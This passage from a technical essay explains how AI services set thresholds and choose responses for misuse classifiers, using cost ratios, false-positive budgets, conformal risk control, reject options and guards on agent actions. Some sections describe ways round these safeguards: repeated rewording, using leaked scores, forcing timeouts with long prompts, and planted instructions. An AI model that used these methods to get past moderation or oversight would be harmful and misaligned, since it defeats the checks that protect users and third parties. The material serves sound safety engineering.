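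| 10 | 9.1% | −49 | 650 | −98,900 |
| 38 | 2.6% | 687 | 687 | −25,289 |
| 100 | 1% | 850 | 695 | −8,990 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 940 | 700 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 950 | 700 | 990 |

If one miss is as bad as 10 false blocks, blocking at A is slightly worse than having no classifier. An ROC curve can't show this because it leaves out both the base rate and how bad each kind of error is.

Net benefit also penalizes poor calibration. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing all of a model's predictions by 10. The area under the ROC curve stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and skips a biopsy he needs.

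Hu made a similar comparison of general-purpose models for content moderation, varying both the base rate of harmful content and the relative cost of a miss. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost under most conditions. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when at most 5% of the content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B did only when harmful content was common and misses had a high relative cost. A ranking of moderation models at one base rate and one cost ratio may therefore not hold for a company with different traffic.

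### Fixing a false positive budget

Many developers set a limit on false positives instead of estimating how much harm a missed detection would do. For instance, they may decide that the service can flag at most 0.05% of harmless requests, and then catch as many harmful ones as they can within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the theory of hypothesis testing it comes from.

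The approach has practical advantages. A company can translate a limit of 0.05% into about 500 refusals a day and ask whether its support staff and customers could tolerate that. It can also measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is harmless, without collecting attacks. The threshold also stays the same when the base rate changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with scores drawn from two bell curves whose centers are two standard deviations apart. A threshold of 1.65 keeps the false positive rate at 5%, whatever the mix of the two classes. By contrast, the threshold that minimizes total errors is 1 when the classes are equally common but drops to 0.65 when the positive class is twice as common as the negative class, which raises the false positive rate from 16% to 25.7%.

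That stability is a drawback when harmful requests become more common. Suppose a wave of attacks raises the base rate in the running example from 0.1% to 1%. Threshold A would then be better than B even if a miss were only about 4 times as bad as a false block, but a company with a fixed budget of 0.05% would stay at B and miss 3,000 harmful requests a day.

A budget still implies a judgment about how many false blocks a miss is worth. A company that chooses B over A is acting as though a miss were less bad than 38 false blocks. The company would do well to work out that number and consider whether it agrees with it.

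Developers can also set the limit on missed attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for general-purpose models that give only a verdict, with no score to set a threshold on. It varies the wording of the system prompt instead, and searches for the prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless requests while keeping the missed-attack rate provably below a limit.

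### How much data a budget needs

Choosing the threshold at which the test data show exactly the permitted false positive rate leaves no margin for sampling error, so the true rate will exceed the limit about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each and, in each one, set the threshold so that the observed false positive rate was at most 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% for about half of the resulting classifiers.

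Their remedy is to hold back some harmless examples, sort them by score and put the threshold at one of the highest scores. How high depends on the limit α and on the risk δ that the developer accepts of exceeding it. The most cautious choice is the very highest score, so that none of the n examples is flagged. If the true false positive rate were α, the chance of seeing no false flags among n harmless examples would be (1 − α)^n. The developer needs this to be at most δ, which means

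n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

A test needs at least 59 harmless examples to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no more than 5%, even if the classifier flags none of them. For a limit of 0.05%, the rate at threshold B, it needs at least 5,990.

Six thousand examples is also the minimum. A classifier whose true false-positive rate was exactly 0.05% would produce three false flags on average in a test that size, and would pass, by producing none, only 5% of the time. Each false flag in the test raises the number of examples required.

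| False flags in the test | Harmless examples needed to show a rate below 0.05%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 |
| 1 | about 9,500 |
| 5 | about 21,000 |
| 10 | about 33,900 |

With 100,000 harmless examples, the test can include up to 38 false flags, an observed rate of 0.038%. More data therefore lets the company choose a threshold that brings the false-flag rate closer to the limit and catches more harmful requests.

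A busy service can collect this much traffic in minutes, and reviewers only have to read the flagged requests to find the false positives. Bounding the miss rate is much harder. Showing that it is below 5% takes at least 59 harmful examples with no misses. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need about 59,000 requests to contain that many, and reviewers would have to find any harmful ones that the classifier missed.

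Small samples also mislead services that learn from complaints. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that turns users' reports of mistakes into general rules about what to allow or refuse. A rule that was right in the only case so far has a perfect record, so the guardrail relies on a rule only when a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy passes a threshold. Operators can require stronger evidence for rules that allow requests than for rules that refuse them.

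### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control also uses labeled examples to set a threshold, but it offers a weaker guarantee and needs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss for each example, such as 1 for a missed harmful request and 0 for a caught one. The company picks a limit, α, for the average loss. It then chooses the most permissive threshold for which

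(total loss on n examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest loss that one example can cause. The formula in effect adds the next, unseen request to the test and assumes that it will go as badly as possible. With a limit of 5% and 99 harmful examples, the company can set the threshold so that 4 of them are missed, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%.

The proof holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or uncalibrated, but it requires the examples and the next request to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The loss must also change in only one direction as the threshold falls. The miss rate meets this condition because lowering the threshold can't cause new misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees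 to other kinds of loss.

Conformal risk control guarantees only that the error rate averaged over many possible sets of examples stays within the limit, so the threshold a company gets from its own set may exceed it. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the pixels showing polyps in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of them. For a false positive limit of 0.05%, conformal risk control needs at least 1,999 harmless examples, while 95% confidence that the company's own threshold meets the limit requires 5,990.

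Researchers have started to apply the method to AI agents. *CORA* (2026) uses it for agents that operate a phone, holding back any action that scores above a threshold. With a limit of 1%, it claims that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The mathematical guarantee is slightly weaker, because the 1% is a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those held back. If the agent carried out only half of its proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it carried out could be harmful. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits and thresholds for the different kinds of field in an agent's tool calls, so that good results on one kind can't hide bad results on another. Kinds with too few examples share a threshold.

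### A test of risk budgets

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested how well different ways of choosing a threshold keep the false omission rate, the share of allowed items that are harmful, within a set budget. System One models are small, fast models that return a score for a decision instead of writing text, and their makers advertise the scores as calibrated probabilities. The study looked at services that block doubtful cases because they can't pass them to a person.

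Three rules were compared for choosing a threshold that keeps the share of allowed items that are harmful within a budget. For a budget of 15%, the naive rule allows everything that scores below 0.15, which would work if the scores were perfectly calibrated. The empirical rule picks the threshold that allows the most harmless items while keeping the observed share of harmful ones within the budget. The third rule applies *Learn then Test* (2021), a statistical method that tries candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. For each candidate, it counts the allowed items and the harmful ones among them, then calculates how likely so few harmful items would be if the true share were exactly at the budget. If that probability is at most 10%, the method certifies the threshold and tries the next one. It stops at the first failure. If it certifies no threshold, the service blocks everything.

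The tests covered 47 combinations of model and data set, with budgets from 5% to 50%. Four of the six data sets were about moderation or safety, and the other two were about finding relevant documents.

| Rule | Share of measurable cases over budget | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Empirical | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn then Test | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The empirical rule went over budget about half the time, as in Tong and colleagues' simulation, but usually only slightly. The naive rule went over by much more when it failed. On Aegis, a data set of mostly harmful prompts, 60.9% of the prompts that one model allowed were harmful, against a budget of 15%. The naive rule can also be needlessly strict. On another data set, a model called Jev accepted 68.7% of the harmless prompts under the naive rule and 96.8% under Learn then Test, while still staying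 within the budget.

Learn then Test stayed within its budgets partly by withholding certificates. At a budget of 5%, it issued them for only 10 of the 47 combinations. Better classifiers got more certificates. After Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned a small open model for 37 minutes on one graphics card, it got certificates on all six data sets at a budget of 15%, up from one.

These budgets wouldn't transfer to a service like the running example, because the false omission rate depends on the base rate. In the tests, between 44% and 67% of the items were in the class that the rules had to catch. Only 0.1% of requests in the running example are harmful, so allowing all of them would give a false omission rate of 0.1%, well within a 5% budget. Threshold B has a rate of 0.03%, and A has 0.005%. To certify even 0.05% by this method, somebody would have to check about 4,600 allowed requests and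 find none harmful.

### Catastrophic harms

Elkan's rule seems to fail when a miss could be catastrophic. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false block, the rule sets the threshold at a probability of one in a million, a thousandth of the base rate. In the running example, once a miss is more than about 19,800 times as bad as a false block, blocking everything is better than using threshold A, so a company that followed this calculation would have to shut down the service.

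A miss seldom leads to catastrophe, because most people who get help with something dangerous never carry it out. If one missed request in 100,000 leads to a disaster as bad as a billion false blocks, the average miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks, and A is still better than shutting down. If blocking would have prevented only a tenth of those disasters, the figure drops to 1,000. These numbers are guesses, but they are the right quantities to estimate, and people can debate each one separately.

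The probabilities are a harder problem, because nobody can check whether a score that means "one in a million" is right. Checking this would take about 3 million labeled requests with no harmful one among them, by the same arithmetic as before. *Beyond Red-Teaming* avoids probabilities by setting a "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received. The classifier then catches every known example, but a single odd or mislabeled example can lower the threshold enough to cause many false flags. The classifier can also still miss future harmful items. The study used 100 harmful examples, which is enough to say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate on similar items is below about 3%.

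A company can also make false flags less disruptive by using a milder response than blocking. If that response bothers harmless users a hundredth as much as a block and prevents the same harm, the threshold can fall from 1% to about 0.01% without increasing the total burden on them. The rule gives extreme results mainly because blocking is the only response it includes.

### Who bears the costs

In Elkan's examples, one bank pays for both kinds of error. In medicine, the patient suffers from either a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy, so it makes sense to base the threshold on the patient's preferences. With AI misuse, a false block harms a user such as a nurse or security engineer, while failing to block a cyberattack harms a victim who may never have used the service. The company sets the threshold, but its own losses from cancelled subscriptions or a scandal may be a poor measure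 of the harm to either.

Stating a ratio or budget explicitly gives people something to dispute, though no formula can settle how to weigh one group's losses against another's. Averages can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose security staff send 10,000 of the million daily requests and receive 400 of the 500 false blocks at threshold B. The overall false positive rate is 0.05%, but theirs is about 4%. A company could give such groups their own budgets, as *Beyond Aggregate Risk* does for fields in tool calls, but it would need about 6,000 harmless examples from each group to verify a limit of 0.05%.

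### Attackers who adapt

All of these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the examples, and attackers have an incentive to write requests that don't. They can also rephrase a refused request and try again. At threshold B, which misses 30% of harmful requests, two independent attempts give an attacker a 51% chance of getting through. At threshold A, which misses 5%, reaching the same chance takes 14 attempts. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they would probably need fewer. Messoudi and Mansar acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover adversarial changes, and say that controlling risk would then require regular recalibration or other adjustments.

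The best argument for setting a threshold by limiting the false positive rate may be that this limit is more likely to hold than a limit on the miss rate, which can fail as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak. Legitimate users such as nurses and security engineers aren't trying to get refused. Their requests do change as new software and news topics appear, but a company can see those changes in its own traffic and measure the false positive rate again.

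## Choosing among several responses

Elkan's rule extends easily to a service that can do more than allow or block. Each response has one cost if the request is harmless and another if it is harmful, so its expected cost is a straight line in p, the probability that the request is harmful:

expected cost = (1 − p) × cost if harmless + p × cost if harmful

The service works this out for every response and picks the lowest. The thresholds are the probabilities at which one line drops below another.

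### The lowest-cost line

Suppose that answering a harmful request does 100 units of damage and that refusing a harmless one does 10. The service can also reroute a request to a weaker model. A harmless user then loses 1 unit, because the answer is a little worse, and a harmful user gets a fifth of the help, so the damage is 20. The three lines are:

- Allow: 100p
- Reroute: 1 + 19p
- Block: 10(1 − p)

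| Probability of harm | Allow | Reroute | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 9.95 | Allow |
| 5% | 5 | 1.95 | 9.5 | Reroute |
| 20% | 20 | 4.8 | 8 | Reroute |
| 50% | 50 | 10.5 | 5 | Block |

Without rerouting, the service should start blocking at 9.1%, where 100p equals 10(1 − p). If it can reroute, it should start doing so at 1.2%, where 100p equals 1 + 19p, and start blocking at 31%, where 1 + 19p equals 10(1 − p). Rerouting therefore replaces full answers for requests between 1.2% and 9.1%, and refusals for requests between 9.1% and 31%.

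Under the general version of Elkan's rule, a response is better than allowing the request when the probability that the request is harmful exceeds b/(b + h), where b is the response's burden on a harmless user and h is the harm it prevents when the request is harmful. This threshold is 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%, for blocking and 1/(1 + 80), or about 1.2%, for rerouting. Rerouting prevents 80% as much harm as blocking at a tenth of the burden, so the service can use it on much weaker evidence.

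A milder response justifies a lower threshold only if it still prevents a good deal of harm. A warning that does 0.5 units of harm to a harmless user and prevents 2 of the 100 units has a threshold of 20%, but it is never the option with the lowest expected harm. The same would be true of rerouting if it did 8 units of harm to harmless users instead of 1.

In the running example, 58% of the requests above threshold B are harmful, compared with 2.6% of those between thresholds A and B. At these costs, the service should block requests above B and reroute those between A and B.

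| Policy | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Block at A | 104,900 |
| Allow everything | 100,000 |
| Block at B | 35,000 |
| Reroute at A, never block | 33,990 |
| Reroute between A and B, block at B | 24,490 |

The combined policy costs 30% less than blocking at B alone, with the same classifier.

### Asking someone: Chow's rule

In the oldest version of this problem, the middle response is to hand the case to somebody else. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a recognition system that can decline to decide, which engineers call a reject option. A "rejected" request here is one that the system sends to a person because the case is too doubtful, not one that the service refuses.

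In the simplest version, allowing a harmful request and blocking a harmless one each carry a loss of 1, and asking a person to review the request carries a loss of c either way. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected loss is p for allowing, 1 − p for blocking, and c for asking. The service should allow when p is below c, block when p is above 1 − c, and ask in between. If c is 0.2, a person reviews every request with a p between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is above 0.5, the service should never ask, because the better of allowing and blocking always has an expected loss of 0.5 or less.

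The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A company mainly needs accurate scores near the thresholds. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes giving each class its own threshold.

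The service needs two separate thresholds when one kind of error is worse than the other. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) works out the general case. If the two errors count as 100 and 10, as above, and the time and delay of a review count as 2, the service should ask a reviewer when the probability of harm is between 2% and 80%.

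That range assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes. If the reviewer passes 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, the line for asking becomes 2.5 + 9.5p instead of flat, and the range shrinks to between 2.8% and 38%. The upper end falls so far because it is risky to send a probably harmful request to a reviewer who might let it through.

Who is asked to confirm a request also matters. A reviewer at the company has no stake in it, but the user may be the attacker, who will say yes when asked "Are you sure?" Asking the user helps when the danger comes from elsewhere, such as an AI agent's mistake or a command that a third party has planted in a web page.

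### How the responses compare

| Response | Harm it prevents | Cost to a harmless user | What an attacker learns | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None now, perhaps some later | Some privacy | Nothing | It can delete the record but not recall the answer |
| Warn | Careless misuse and agents' mistakes | An interruption | That a classifier fired | Yes, the user just continues |
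| Reroute | Harm that requires the stronger model | A worse answer | That a classifier fired, if the switch is visible | Mostly, by answering again with the stronger model |
| Review | Most of it, if the request waits | A delay, and a stranger reads the conversation | Little, unless the request waits | Yes, by releasing the request |
| Block | All the help this service would have given | No answer | That a classifier fired, and sometimes why | Yes, but the user has lost time |

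Logging is never the best response when a company considers only a single request, because it prevents no harm and takes slightly more resources than allowing the request. Its benefits come later, when a pattern across many requests leads the company to close an account or retrain a classifier, so a fair comparison with other responses has to include an estimate of those benefits. Most services can also combine logging with any other response, such as blocking the request.

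Some refusals give attackers more information than others. When a guardrail blocks a request, Mistral's service returns an error that lists the score and threshold for each category. In Mistral's example, a prompt scored 0.3 for sexual content against a threshold of 0.1. These details go to the developer, who needs them to investigate mistakes. If the developer's application passes them on to the user, an attacker can reword a prompt and see whether the score fell, which is far more useful than a bare refusal.

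Rerouting can be just as visible. When Anthropic's API falls back to another model, as it does for some requests to Claude Fable 5, it reports the switch, and outsiders can detect this automatically. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, stops and records a refusal whenever the API switches from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 after the cyber filter fires. A silent switch would reveal less, but harmless users who got a poor answer would not know why.

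The last column of the table is a reason to prefer responses that the company can reverse. It can release a wrongly delayed request an hour later, but it can't take back information it has already given a user. So it makes sense to hold doubtful requests while a slower check runs, if users will put up with the wait. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company sometimes runs its most expensive check alongside the conversation instead, so that users don't wait, and can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe. By then the user may have read part of the answer.

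Products don't always make graded responses easy. *Moderations guardrails*, the documentation from DataRobot, which sells AI software to businesses, lists three actions: block, report, and replace, which swaps the text for a sanitized version. Each guard can have only one action and one condition that triggers it, so a customer who wants to remove personal details at a score of 0.5 and block at 0.9 needs two guards. Mistral's built-in guardrails list blocking as their only action, so customers who want anything milder have to write their own policy using the raw scores.

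### When the classifier fails

Classifiers crash, time out and lose their network connections, so the action policy has to cover requests that never get a score. Engineers say a system fails open if it lets these requests through, and fails closed if it blocks them.

DataRobot's guards fail open by default. If a guard doesn't respond within 10 seconds, the request goes ahead unless the customer has changed the timeout action to "block". Mistral has a "block_on_error" setting for each guardrail. When it is on and the moderation service fails, the user's request also fails, with an error message that gives the reason. Mistral's documentation doesn't state a default, but its code examples all turn the setting on.

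Choosing the response with the lowest expected loss also suggests what to do when the classifier returns no score. The best estimate of p is then the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, with the losses used above, the expected loss is 0.1 for allowing a request, 1.02 for rerouting it and 9.99 for blocking it, so the service should fail open. If a miss did 100,000 units of damage instead of 100, the expected loss from allowing would be 100 and the service should fail closed. A company that runs several classifiers might therefore want a different setting for each harm.

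The estimate changes if an earlier check has already flagged the request. Of the requests above threshold A, 8.7% are harmful. If a second check on one of those requests times out, the expected loss is 8.7 for allowing it, 9.1 for blocking it and only 2.7 for rerouting it.

Attackers may also learn to cause failures, for example by sending very long prompts that take more than 10 seconds to scan. Requests that time out would then be harmful far more often than average. A company that fails open should at least log those requests and check a sample, and should start rerouting them if more than about 1.2% are harmful.

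### Agents that take actions

Operators have more reason to want a response between allowing and blocking when an agent can send emails, delete files and spend money. Many of its actions are safe in some situations and unsafe in others, and someone who knows the situation can often tell which in seconds. Two systems from 2026 add such responses in different ways.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a small guard model that reviews each of an agent's actions before it is carried out and chooses whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. "Ask" covers actions that the guard can't approve with the information it has, such as a payment with no amount, a file name that matches two files, or an approval that the user has only heard about secondhand. "Refuse" covers actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as leaking internal data or destroying audit records.

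The guard assigns a probability to each of its three options. If "refuse" has the highest probability, it refuses. Otherwise it ignores that option and computes

q = P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)]

The guard executes the action if q is at least τ, a threshold set by the operator. Otherwise, it asks. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.2 for refuse. Then q is 0.625, so the guard would ask with τ set to 0.68 and execute with τ set to 0.5. Operators can change τ to make the guard more or less cautious without retraining it, but they can't make it refuse less.

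They can't make it refuse more, either. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, q is 0.5, and under this rule a guard with a low τ carries out an action that has a 30% chance of being unacceptable. A guard using a rule based on costs would at least ask first.

To train the guard, Chen and colleagues had an agent perform tasks on real software that they hosted, including a password manager, a health records system and a ticketing system. They added examples from five public benchmarks, bringing the total to 9,203 actions. Two language models labeled every action, and the researchers resolved conflicting labels and checked the whole test set.

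| Guard | Accuracy | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

The comparison favors Safety Sentry because only its model was trained on this labeling scheme. Stronger general-purpose models have also come out since. DeepSeek-V3's result shows that a guard can seem unobtrusive simply because it rarely asks. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.68 on the test data, which usually inflates measured accuracy, but a threshold of 0.65 chosen on separate data gave almost the same accuracy.

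The threshold that minimized the sum of the two asking errors was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for the ticketing system. On an email service that the guard had never seen, accuracy fell to 85.4%, and the guard asked for needless confirmation on 16.5% of the actions it should have executed. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 20 harmless steps has a 65% chance of interrupting its user needlessly at least once when the error rate is 5%, and a 97% chance when it is 16.5%. People who get many such prompts tend to start approving them without reading.

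Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, check an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. Nine fixed rules look for problems such as missing permissions and irreversible actions, and an inspector scans the details for passwords and sensitive files. Each problem gets a severity. A small statistical model also gives the plan a calibrated risk score. NEXUS then goes down this list and takes the first response that applies:

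- Two or more critical problems: block.
- One critical problem: block if the risk score is at least 0.75, and otherwise ask the user to confirm.
- A high-severity problem: ask the user to confirm.
- A medium-severity problem: send the plan back to the agent for revision.
- No problems, but a risk score of at least 0.70: ask the user to confirm.
- Anything else: allow.

On 128 synthetic test plans, NEXUS stopped 94.2% of the unsafe plans and 4% of the safe ones. It chose the correct response out of four for 64.1% of the plans, compared with 36.7% using the rules alone. The whole gain came from 35 plans that the rules alone would have sent to the user but the risk score correctly moved to "block".

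Hossain and colleagues then tried many settings for the two thresholds. NEXUS stopped the same shares of unsafe and safe plans at every setting. Only its accuracy in choosing among the four responses changed, ranging from 59.4% to 66.7%. The researchers conclude that operators can adjust the thresholds "without compromising safety guarantees".

That conclusion depends on counting a request for confirmation as stopping the plan. The rules had already caught nearly everything that NEXUS could catch in this data, so the thresholds mostly determined whether a plan was blocked or sent to the user for confirmation. If users approved a third of the plans they were asked about, moving those 35 plans from "block" back to "confirm" would let about 12 unsafe plans run.

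The formula that Hossain and colleagues use to weigh safety against convenience has a related gap, because it doesn't account for how much harm each response prevents. It assigns a penalty of 0 to allowing, 0.1 to revision, 0.3 to confirmation and 1 to blocking, and adds further penalties for allowing an unsafe plan and for interfering with a safe one. Revision, confirmation and blocking all avoid the penalty for allowing an unsafe plan, so revision has the lowest total of the three however likely the plan is to be unsafe, and a policy that minimized the total would never block anything.

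NEXUS did worse on 200 plans written to avoid the wording of its rules. It stopped 16 of the 35 safe plans, mostly by asking for confirmation. It never chose revision, the right response for 40 plans, and instead allowed 15 of them and asked the user about the other 25. GPT-4o chose the right response for 55.5% of the plans, compared with 43.5% for NEXUS, but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS takes 0.2 milliseconds. Both results suggest that detecting a problem in a plan is much easier than choosing what to do about it.

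### When one probability isn't enough

If the consequences of each response depend only on whether the request is harmful, an action policy needs just a single probability, as Tanner's ideal observer does. In practice, the consequences also depend on how severe the harm is, who is asking, and what the model would say.

Take three requests that each have a 5% chance of being harmful, and suppose again that rerouting removes four-fifths of the harm.

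| Damage if harmful | Allow | Reroute | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 9.5 | Allow |
| 100 | 5 | 1.95 | 9.5 | Reroute |
| 10,000 | 500 | 101 | 9.5 | Block |

The same probability can call for different responses, depending on how severe the harm would be. Most services handle this by running a separate classifier for each kind of harm, with its own thresholds. That works as long as severity doesn't vary much within a category. It works poorly for "cyber misuse", which might include both a prank on a roommate's laptop and an attack on a power station.

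A user's identity affects both the likelihood of harm and the damage done by refusing. A request for exploit code from a verified security team is less likely to be harmful than the same request from a new anonymous account, and refusing it does more damage because the team needs the code for its work. A classifier given only the text can't account for either difference.

Chen and colleagues measured how much context of this kind matters. They built pairs of records with the same task and proposed action, and added a note about the user to one record in each pair. The note might say that the user wants to confirm anything irreversible, or has already approved routine work of this sort, and it always changed the correct response. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 72.5% of the records without notes and 56.5% of those with them. Safety Sentry, which had been trained on such notes, scored 88.4% and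 87.0%. On a separate set of 100 examples, its accuracy was 87% with the original notes and 81% when the notes were contradictory or out of date. A system that relies on context has to keep it correct and stop attackers from writing it.

The third factor is the model's answer. A harmful request does no damage if the answer is useless or harmless, and an innocent-looking request can lead to a dangerous answer. Classifiers that process answers as well as requests partly account for this, but only after the model has started to write.

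Conversely, a check on an agent's actions can fail because it doesn't account for the reason behind them. Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools. Its F1 was 0.59, no better than the rules alone, because the plans looked alike and the tasks differed in the user's request, which NEXUS doesn't take as input.

A company can still separate detection from response, but the detection stage should pass on more than one number, for instance a probability and a severity, and the policy should combine these with what the company knows about the account. This makes the policy more complex. A policy with four levels of severity and three levels of trust has 12 sets of thresholds, and a company would need thousands of labeled examples to verify the error rates in each.

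### Models that read the rules

Another approach is to give a language model the written rules and have it judge each case. OpenAI released two models for this purpose in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. The developer supplies a plain-language policy and the content, and the model reasons about the policy and returns a label.

An ordinary classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people labeled under the policy, not on the policy itself, so changing the rules requires new labels and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the policy text instead. A video game forum could write a rule about discussions of cheating and apply it the same day. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

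As with other prompted models, the wording of the prompt then sets the threshold. The choice of response can stay separate, since OpenAI leaves developers to decide "how, if at all," to use the labels. The company's own version, Safety Reasoner, also sorts answers into detailed categories that determine the response. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict policies and relaxes them as it learns about the risks.

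OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy on a test in which the model applied several policies at once and had to get all of them right.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
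| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 76.7% |

The percentages are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, the models scored similarly, and the smaller safeguard model did slightly better than the larger one.

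Safety reasoning is flexible but takes a lot of compute, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. The company uses smaller classifiers to select what the reasoning model processes. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Safety reasoning suits new or fast-changing harms, for which nobody has that many examples.

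Developers can read the model's reasoning when handling a user's appeal, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, such as language that doesn't match the policy the model was given. *LPG* (2026) reports a similar problem in guard models that reason freely, which tend to skim the policy and rely on safety habits from their training. A company that changed its rules might therefore see less change in the labels than it expected. LPG's remedy is a fixed template that makes the model identify the relevant rules and assess each one.

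Attackers write some of the text that these models read, so they can also include instructions to the model. In a chat test where a user's message tried to trick the model into saying a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the safeguard models for chat, and the test didn't measure how often a planted instruction would change a label, but the result suggests that developers should check this.

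Newer designs are meant to keep the editable rules but need less processing. *AdaGuard* (2026) predicts how hard each rule will be to apply to the text and reasons only about the hard ones. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which reviews agents' actions, arranges the rules in a tree that operators can edit. It takes about 240 milliseconds per review and was 93.7% accurate, about the same as a text-generating guard that took nearly nine times as long. Its accuracy varied widely by task, though. On a test of software vulnerabilities, it was 97% for single functions and 50% for pairs of functions.

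A model that gives only a verdict is hard to combine with the lowest-cost line. The reasoning guard described earlier, for example, gave hardly any scores in the middle range, where the system would reroute or ask. An operator could instead write separate policies for "block" and "reroute", but would have no direct way to calculate the costs implied by either policy's wording.

### Safe completions

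OpenAI has also moved part of the decision into the model that answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to limit what it says instead of choosing between full help and a refusal. The model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives general information without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

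One example is a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question was worded neutrally, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more sinister, although both versions asked for the same facts. Given the neutral version, GPT-5 declined to provide the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

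During training, one model scores each answer for safety, s, and another scores it for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a full answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A refusal with useful alternatives might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is more than a very helpful but slightly unsafe answer would get (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45). Because the safety score falls gradually, a serious violation loses more reward than a minor one.

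Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model that learned safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other model on clearly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. OpenAI ran these tests itself, under its own policies.

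The behavior proved hard to get right in an outside test. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Each set had a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. The researchers scored answers for helpfulness and gave unsafe answers zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56 out of 1. The average can't get near 1 because malicious prompts leave little room for safe help, but GPT-5.4 scored only 0.63 even on the dual-use prompts. GPT-5.4 had also written the prompts, which may have raised its scores.

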